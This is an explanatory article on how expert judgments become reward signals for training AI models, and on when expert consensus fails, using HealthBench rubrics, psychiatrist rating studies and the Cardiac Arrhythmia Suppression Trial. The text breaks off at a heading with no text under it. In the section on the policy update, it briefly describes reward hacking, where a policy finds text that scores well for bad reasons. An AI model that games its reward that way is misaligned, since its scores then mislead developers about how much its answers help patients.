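# What a reward model should be trained to track when expert consensus and outcomes diverge

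## How do practitioners' judgments become the reward an AI model is trained on?

A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model, called the policy, and developers use those scores to train the policy. Over many rounds, training makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring answers. Developers can check answers to arithmetic or coding problems directly, but they can rarely do this for medical, psychological or other professional advice. For such advice, they usually ask practitioners which answers they approve of and build the reward from the replies.

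Training a model on practitioners' judgments is sensible for most questions, because practitioners know a great deal. It becomes a problem when qualified people agree but their agreement is a poor predictor of what helps. A policy trained on their approval will learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. How serious that is, and what a developer could use instead, depends on how they turn a judgment into a number.

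### One question, two answers

A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot what she should know about insulin, which her doctor wants her to start. She is scared of needles and worries about low blood sugar. The policy writes two answers. Answer A explains why doctors prescribe insulin when tablets no longer control blood sugar, when to measure it, and which symptoms mean it is too low. It also mentions that modern pens have very fine needles and tells her to leave dosing to her doctor. Answer B covers the same ground but leaves out the needles, and it adds that her kidneys already show damage, which she never said. The case and answer A come from *HealthBench*, a documentation page for Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests. Answer B is hypothetical.

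A physician reads two answers to a question and picks the one they prefer. The training data record only the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Developers collect thousands of these records and fit the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The rules of a board game supply the score, but here developers first have to learn it from people, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

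The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that a physician prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that partway through training r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.82 that the physician picks A. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the physician's actual choice. The physician picked A, so the loss is 0.20. Had the physician picked B, the loss would have been 1.70, and the correction to the scores would have been about four and a half times as large.

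Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 0.82, so a score on its own has no unit and no natural zero. If four physicians in five prefer A, the loss is lowest when the formula gives 0.8, which happens at a difference of 1.39, the natural logarithm of the four-to-one odds. The difference between two scores from a well-fitted reward model therefore estimates the log-odds that a physician from the rating pool would prefer one answer to the other. Nothing in the calculation refers to the woman with diabetes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the learned function as an approximation of human preferences and the true reward as unobserved.

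The formula also rests on assumptions that don't always hold for real raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores counts, and it doesn't matter which rater made the comparison. A physician who cares most about frightened patients and a colleague who cares most about invented facts will both feed the same score, so the result depends on how many of each the developer hired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

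Once the reward model is ready, the physicians drop out and the policy update begins. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the following quantity, in the version that *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives:

score − λ × log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Suppose answer A scores 2.0, λ is 0.1, and the policy has become ten times as likely to write A as the starting model was. The penalty is then 0.23 and the net value is 1.77. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on physicians' judgments of only certain kinds of answer. A policy that moves far from those kinds may find text that scores well for bad reasons, which is called reward hacking.

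### Scoring with a rubric

A pairwise choice shows that A beat B without showing why. The alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. Inspect Evals gives six for the insulin case, and they separate the two answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | +5 | met | met |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | met | met |
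| Addresses fear of needles | +6 | met | not met |
| Recommends consulting a provider on dosing | +4 | met | met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | not met | met |
| Explanation too technical | −2 | not met | not met |
| Total | 22 possible | 22 | 8 |

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible total. Answer A gets 22/22, or 1.00. Answer B gets 8/22, or 0.36, and a reader can see that it lost six points over the needles and eight over the kidneys.

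Rubrics are practical because an expert writes one once and a language model can then apply it to any number of answers, checking one criterion at a time. The choice of criteria and weights still reflects the experts' opinion, and people differ in how they weigh criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets an "essential" criterion at 1.0, an "important" one at 0.7, an "optional" one at 0.3, and the avoidance of a pitfall at 0.9. With those weights, an invented fact lowers the score slightly less than a missing essential point does. In the insulin rubric, an invented fact lowers the score by more than any single point can raise it.

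### How HealthBench was made

The best-known rubrics of this kind belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well language models handle health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations are simulated, according to the news site The Decoder, so there are no patient outcomes for them.

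All of the criteria measure properties of an answer's text. Completeness accounts for 39% of them, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, and communication and following instructions for the remaining 12%.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation. OpenAI also identified 34 consensus criteria, behaviours that physicians strongly agreed a good answer should show, such as directing someone with an emergency to urgent care. At least one of these criteria applies to 3,671 of the conversations.

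The language model GPT-4.1 does the grading. To find out whether it could stand in for physicians, OpenAI had physicians grade answers too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments, each recording whether one answer had "met" or "not met" one consensus criterion, usually with two physicians per case. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that standard is fairly loose because they split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians' opinion thus supplied the criteria, the weights and the check on the grader. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to this reliance on physicians' opinion.

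### From test to training reward

A test becomes a reward when someone trains a model on its score or a similar one. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, did this the same year. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, they gave GPT-4o a reference answer and had it write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The model they trained, a small open one called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, scored them against the rubric.

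The update used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If the group consisted only of the two insulin answers, the average would be 0.68. A would score 0.32 above it and B 0.32 below, so the update would make A's wording more likely and B's less likely.

The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating, instead of using the weighted sum.

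Gunjal and colleagues also tried the physicians' own rubrics, training on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing on 1,000 others. Training with physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics and 23.9% for the plain rating. When the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. So a language model can write the rubric about as well as physicians can, provided it sees a good answer first. The practitioner's judgment then enters through the reference answer, where it is harder to spot. All these gains were measured on HealthBench itself, so they reflect how much closer the trained policy came to what physicians had asked for, and don't measure whether it would do patients more good.

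In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) involved physicians more directly. They began with 7,034 health questions from public chatbot data, each with two answers and an ordinary user's preference between them. Three physicians then judged each pair themselves. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. The majority view became the label, so the labels did not distinguish split votes from unanimous ones. The physicians matched the users' original choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so the choice of raters evidently changes the reward a good deal.

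GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each pair, one physician corrected it, and a second audited the corrections. The whole process took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or a little over two dollars per example. That price partly explains why developers like expert approval as a training signal, because following 7,034 patients for a year would cost far more.

Lyu and colleagues found physicians' time too expensive for the method to scale. They condensed the recurring patterns into 119 general principles, such as staying calm while conveying that a symptom may be serious, and had GPT-5.1 turn these into rubrics for another 16,872 questions. They used the material for what they call offline alignment, which means training on data prepared in advance, without a judge scoring new answers at every step. Training on the physician-checked examples alone raised a small model's score, that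 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 5.2% to 22.9% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

The 34 consensus criteria have also been used in training, though indirectly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, and only the criteria relevant to a question count towards the score. A panel of one physician and eight health researchers and engineers decided on the tree's contents.

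Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on the user-facing questions from HealthBench's consensus subset, rewarding answers by their score on the tree's own criteria. Test scores rose by 40% to 67%, with the largest gain for the smallest model. They chose that subset because physicians agree on it, which they believe makes it a "low-variance, high-reliability" target. Reinforcement learning does run more smoothly with a consistent reward, but such a reward can still favor wrong answers, and agreement was the only reason they gave for trusting this one.

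### Training on simulated patients

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to imitating a clinic by training Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole consultations. The model questions a simulated patient for up to 60 turns, then files a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. Another copy of Gemini plays the patient, using one of about 57,000 generated cases, and some of these patients hide symptoms or resist advice.

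At the end, a stronger Gemini model grades the encounter. The main reward has a maximum of 3 points. Management counts for three ninths of it, diagnosis for two ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and style for one ninth each. Penalties are then subtracted. A consultation that earned 80% on every dimension would get 2.4 points, but a single contraindicated action would lower its score by 3.0, to −0.6.

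Physicians then read pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases and its untrained base model in 10.3%, and the rest were ties. Their preference was strongest on how completely the model gathered information (90.7%) and weaker on its diagnostic assessment (66.0%). More than half the comparisons on the safety of the management plan were ties.

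This is a large effect from a careful comparison, but it measures clinicians' preferences on simulated patients. Each simulated case has a correct diagnosis because the case generator assigned one, but nothing in the simulation establishes which treatment is correct. The simulator does not model the effects of prescribed drugs, the policy never receives the results of tests it orders, and the encounter ends after one visit. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on "proxy metrics rather than definitive patient outcomes".

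The closest thing to an outside check in their results is a set of 200 scenarios that other researchers had derived from real hospital records. On these scenarios, diagnostic accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that the patient gets better.

### What the score could stand for

A medical reward could track at least three things. The first is what experts approve, which is the main component of the reward in every system described so far. The second is what graded evidence supports, meaning the findings of trials and reviews, weighted by how well each kind of study guards against error. The third is what happens to people afterwards.

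Kaul and Khurshid draw the lines in nearly the same places. They separate clinicians' opinion from written syntheses such as guidelines, and both from real treatment outcomes, which they define as what actually happened to real patients, observed together with the treatment they had received. (Guidelines straddle the first two targets, since their authors mix trial evidence with consensus.)

The insulin question shows how much these standards can differ. Answer A scores perfectly on expert approval. Judging it on graded evidence would require knowing whether trials favour starting insulin in someone like her over the alternatives, and how certain that finding is. The rubric has no criterion for this. It awards five points for explaining the indication, whether or not the indication is sound. Judging the answer on outcomes would require knowing whether she started the injections, whether she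 had dangerously low blood sugar, and how her eyes and kidneys were years later. It is quite possible that a plainer answer would lead to better outcomes than A, but scoring only the text could not show this.

Very little current work on medical language models uses the real outcomes of treatment as the target. A systematic review by Chen and colleagues (2026) covered 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found 789 that at least nominally concerned treatment. Kaul and Khurshid examined those 789 and found that 88.9% used guidelines or human opinion as the ground truth. Only 16 of the 4,609 offered a reusable test of treatment that drew on real outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid also surveyed general-purpose medical models and found that only small ones built purely from electronic health records had learned from treatments paired with their results.

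In the study of measurement, a construct is the thing one wants to measure or improve, such as a patient's health. No single label captures it fully, but a model must still be trained on one, such as a physician's tick, a guideline's recommendation or an entry in a hospital record. The construct gap is the difference between the construct and that label.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues coined the term "construct gap" in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) to describe a fault in recorded outcomes. In their example, a child-abuse hotline, the construct is whether a child is at risk, but the label in the data is whether the authorities later removed the child from home. Many children at risk stay at home with other kinds of help. Switching from approval to outcomes therefore replaces one construct gap with another, and which gap is smaller will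 vary by field.

The reliability of ratings is how much raters agree with one another, or with themselves on another day. Their validity is how well they measure what they are meant to measure. If two physicians both tick "gives safety monitoring instructions" for answer A, the rating is reliable. It is valid as a measure of safety only if patients who read such answers come to less harm.

A second physician can repeat the ratings in an afternoon to check their reliability. Checking their validity requires outside evidence to compare them with, which nobody has collected for most health advice. Agreement between physicians doesn't establish validity. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend learning from experts on the cases where they are consistent, but warn that consistency can also come from shared mistakes or shared bias, and that the data alone can't show whether it does.

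## What does agreement among experts show?

When a developer asks several experts the same question, the experts may disagree, agree on the right answer, or agree on a wrong one. The developer can see disagreement in the ratings, but when the experts agree, the ratings look the same whether their answer is right or wrong. To tell which it is, the developer needs to know something about how the experts came to agree.

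### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts disagree a great deal about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models wrote to 90 invented messages. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing where they differed.

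Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Suppose all three psychiatrists give one answer a 5 and another a 2. All the variation is between the answers, so the ICC is 1. Now suppose one psychiatrist gives both answers a 5, another gives both a 4 and the third gives both a 2. The ratings depend only on who gave them, so the ICC is 0. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or higher is excellent.

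The psychiatrists agreed most on active listening (0.295) and least on boundaries (0.087), which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do. Agreement for all eight qualities together was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers.

Averaging several raters' scores gives a more reliable score. With k raters, the reliability of the average is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), which comes to 0.525 for these three psychiatrists. By the same formula, raising the overall figure above 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists, and doing so for boundaries would take 32, which is more than most developers hire per answer.

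The ICC also drops when the answers are of similar quality, however carefully people rate them. Four modern chatbots may well have written fairly similar answers, which could explain some of the low figures but not all of them, because the psychiatrists also used the scales in consistently different ways. On average, Expert A gave 4.19, Expert B 3.76 and Expert C 3.64.

The experts disagreed more when the stakes were higher. The typical distance between a rating and the panel's average was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed subjects, although the distance was marginally higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to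 chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about 0.14 points.

Interviews with the psychiatrists revealed three different ideas of a good answer. Expert A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and marked down answers that were safe but cold. Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and was the strictest of the three.

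When rating boundaries, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, because C wanted a chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4. Both psychiatrists applied their standards consistently. A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1, and a reward model trained on the midpoint would learn a standard that neither holds.

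A bigger panel would only make that midpoint more stable. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters to declare their clinical framework beforehand and keeping the ratings separate. Their panel had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each rated every answer only once, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was from day to day.

### Writing a rubric that produces agreement

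Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, since long discussion might only make raters conform. The history of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, gives some reason to think that a different rubric can help. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed clinicians used an early version to rate simulated conversations. They agreed only 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately.

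The developers then cut down the questions and arranged them in a flow. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that clinicians who had calibrated beforehand reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with the revised rubric. The early figures weren't corrected for chance, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. The improvement also concerns suicide risk, one of the topics on which the three psychiatrists disagreed most.

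So agreement depends partly on the form. If a rubric had a yes-or-no item for whether the chatbot said it was an AI, Experts A and C would agree on nearly every answer but still disagree about whether saying so helps the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tests VERA-MH's automated judge, uses the clinicians' consensus as the reference standard. Its conversations are also simulated, so there are no outcomes to check that consensus against.

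### Where physicians disagree on HealthBench

Physicians also judge the HealthBench criteria with a yes or no, and they still disagree on more than a fifth of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas broke down the variance in these judgments by source. Differences in how readily physicians marked criteria as met accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case, meaning a particular answer judged against a particular criterion.

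This differs from the pattern among the psychiatrists, where it mattered a great deal who was rating. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for general strictness than a five-point scale does. These physicians probably also have personal standards on particular criteria, as Expert C did on boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such standards, the criterion's share fell by about half and the case-level share stayed the same. Removing the votes of seven physicians who graded unusually lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by excluding such raters.

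The 81.8% mixes considered reactions to a case with chance, and the two can't be separated because no physician graded the same case twice. Chance could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Most cases also had only two graders, so a majority can seldom settle a disagreement.

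One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is unsettled. A separate group process had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which made it possible to check:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

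Missing information doubled the rate of disagreement, while real medical ambiguity made no difference. Developers can therefore prevent some disagreements by writing more complete cases, but these two factors explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

In the row on medical ambiguity, physicians agreed just as often on questions that medicine hasn't settled as on questions with no uncertainty. This is a problem for a reward model, because it makes their agreement a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. They may have agreed partly because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty without agreeing on the treatment, and the criteria about hedging did have the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2%.

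### When expert opinion is the only standard

In medicine, we could in principle check experts' judgments against what happens to patients. That is much harder in AI safety research, where much of the work concerns systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test of whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones, and argues that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks.

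A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues checked whether a preference was more than one person's taste by comparing it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterward they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only when the researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. In those cases it was 68%, based on just 65 comparisons.

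The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and that researcher's preference serves as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores match it about 77% of the time. This figure describes the filtered pairs and is weak evidence of how well researchers judge proposals in general.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the labels 60% of the time. The model may have poor judgment, or the labels may partly reflect the habits of ten people. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show which explanation is right. In 23% of the disagreements that came up in discussion, the researchers had different factual expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. Experiments could settle many of those. In another 21% they weighed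 importance, novelty and tractability differently, which no experiment would settle, and in 17% one of them had simply misread the text. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the conversation.

### How much five unanimous experts are worth

Filtering for agreement, as Baig and colleagues did, is a natural response to noisy labels. Whether it also selects for correct labels depends on why the experts agree.

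Suppose five experts each say whether a treatment does more good than harm. Each is right 70% of the time, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and all five say yes. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 0.1681, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. The probability that a unanimous panel is right is therefore

0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) = 0.986

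Five fairly mediocre experts have produced a very reliable verdict. Now suppose that half the time they don't think independently, and all five repeat one source, such as a textbook, that is itself right 70% of the time. They are then unanimous and right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1681 = 0.434, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0024 = 0.151. The probability that a unanimous panel is right falls to

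0.434 / (0.434 + 0.151) = 0.74

That is barely better than asking one of them. The same calculation for other amounts of copying gives:

| How often all five copy one source | Chance that they are unanimous | Chance that a unanimous panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.17 | 0.986 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Half the time | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Each expert is right 70% of the time in every row. Copying makes the panel look more reliable because it is unanimous far more often, but it adds no information. A developer who saw only the ratings would probably prefer the panel in the bottom row.

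Hiring more experts doesn't solve this. If fifty experts copy half the time and all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.70, slightly lower than for five. Fifty independent experts will almost never be unanimous, so if all fifty agree, they have almost certainly copied.

Keeping only unanimous labels has a similar effect. If five experts all copy a shared source half the time, about 85% of their unanimous verdicts come from that source, so the remaining labels mostly reflect its opinions. Any method that learns from cases where experts are consistent runs this risk. If the source is right only 40% of the time on some topic, a unanimous panel is right 49% of the time, even though each member working alone would be right 70% of the time.

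In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores represents log-odds. If a developer wanted it to represent the log-odds that the preferred answer is correct, a 5–0 vote should produce a difference of 4.2 when the experts are independent and about 1.1 when they copy half the time. The votes are the same in both cases, so the reward model cannot learn from them which difference to use.

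Real experts often share sources. Physicians in one specialty read the same guidelines and train under people who read the earlier editions, and trials have overturned a fair number of practices that most of them endorsed. Putting raters in separate rooms stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove the effect of years of shared training. The example exaggerates this dependence, because real experts seldom copy a source outright. They rely on it to different degrees, so the true figure for a given panel will lie between the extremes.

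### When experience makes people good at judging

Whether a profession's shared opinion is reliable depends on how its members formed it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

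They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both. Some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and the test then shows them whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price.

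Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. A colleague watching him would have found his record impressive and might well have adopted his method.

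Skill also varies by task within a profession, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite James Shanteau's review of occupations, which listed physicians and nurses among both the good and the poor performers, depending on the task. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists appeared only among the poor performers. A psychotherapist sees immediately how a patient reacts to a remark, but information about how the patient fares years later is scarce and hard to interpret.

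Someone who rates a chatbot's answers gets no feedback on those ratings. A physician may have learned from treating patients which symptoms are urgent, and that knowledge helps in judging whether an answer mentions them. It helps less in judging whether a frightened stranger will act on the answer, because the physician never finds out whether the person did. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study raised the same problem. One remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", and another pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years.

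Confidence isn't much of a guide either. People feel sure when the information they have is consistent, according to Kahneman and Klein, and consistent information can still be wrong. In *TASTE*, researchers who had discussed the proposals agreed more when they were strongly confident, but the test can't show whether strong confidence also went with better proposals.

### Clinicians against formulas

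The longest-running check on expert judgment compares experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, made the same comparison across 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, about equal to the clinicians in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a difference of roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and their training and experience made little difference.

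In one of the older studies, on electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a scale of 30 weighted items identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Many of those items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the psychiatrists had noticed useful things but were poor at combining them into a prediction.

Inconsistency is a large part of the trouble, since people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgments and then tested it on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied that clinician's rules the same way every time.

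A reward model trained on experts' ratings is a more elaborate formula of this kind. It may well judge more accurately than the individual experts who trained it, because it averages out their lapses. But averaging removes only errors that vary from one judgment to the next, so the model will reproduce an error that all the experts make every time.

The size of the formulas' advantage is debatable. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the fuller report of the 136 studies, put it at about 10% on average and found clinicians substantially better in 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The differences are modest, but nearly all of them favor the formulas.

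Kahneman and Klein also object to reading the results as proof that experts are incompetent. Most of the studies involved noisy, complicated situations in which the formulas were often wrong too. People generally find a simple, reliable cue if one exists and they get enough practice and prompt feedback. A formula needs a reliable measure of the result, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change much. Parole boards have all of these, more or less, but nobody has recorded the results of most of the advice that chatbots give.

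Clinicians have long answered that their job is to change what happens to a patient, not to predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that the patient will do better with it than without it. That is true, but most of the formulas in these studies predicted something else. A formula can predict very accurately which patients will relapse under their usual care and still not help a clinician choose a treatment that would prevent relapse.

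## How often have trials overturned established medical practice?

To find out whether a treatment helps, researchers run a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign patients to get either the treatment or a placebo, an older treatment or nothing. The groups start out much alike, so if one later does better, the treatment is probably the reason.

Sometimes a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or an earlier standard of care. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues call this a medical reversal in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019). Reversals are a problem for a reward model trained on approval, because many physicians approve of the practice up to the trial and some still do for years afterward.

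### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s cardiologists had drugs that suppressed these beats, and many prescribed them because they believed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that in April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs. Some took them for other rhythm disorders.

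Nobody knew whether suppressing the extra heartbeats saved lives, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). They had mild symptoms or none.

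The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found one that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 entered the comparison, where chance decided whether they got the drug or a placebo. By the standard that cardiologists were using, the treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the trial. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

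| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, or one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. They stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths.

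Cardiologists could hardly have noticed the harm in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.6 without the drugs, and one such doctor in five would see no deaths. The heart monitor quickly and clearly showed the extra beats disappearing, but it didn't show how the drugs affected survival. Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that earlier work with more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the harm.

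### How much cardiologists had agreed

The treatment was common, but it's less clear that cardiologists agreed on it. In a national survey from around that time, about half of the cardiologists who responded gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in CAST, but only a quarter of those contacted responded. Cardiologists also knew that the drugs could be dangerous. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), 98% of the 65 university cardiologists who responded had seen these drugs make a patient's arrhythmia worse.

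*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's account of how the field came to look more united than it was. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether companies had to prove before approval that a drug reduced deaths, or only that it reduced extra heartbeats. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the panel, had support from several of the companies. According to Holman, Morganroth repeatedly prevented discussion of whether suppressing the extra beats helped patients. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, and outsiders got the impression that the experts agreed. Yet Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

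Leefmann assumes this history is correct and doesn't test it. If it is, many cardiologists were relying on one source with a commercial interest in the answer, so their agreement was little better evidence than one expert's opinion.

In 1988, a reward model's scores would have depended on whom the developer hired. If ordinary cardiologists had split evenly between prescribing a drug and leaving the patient alone, the two answers would have received about the same Bradley-Terry score. If the developer had instead hired a panel from the conference and nine in ten had preferred prescribing, that answer would have scored 2.2 higher, even though it more than doubled the risk of death.

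### Three surveys of reversals

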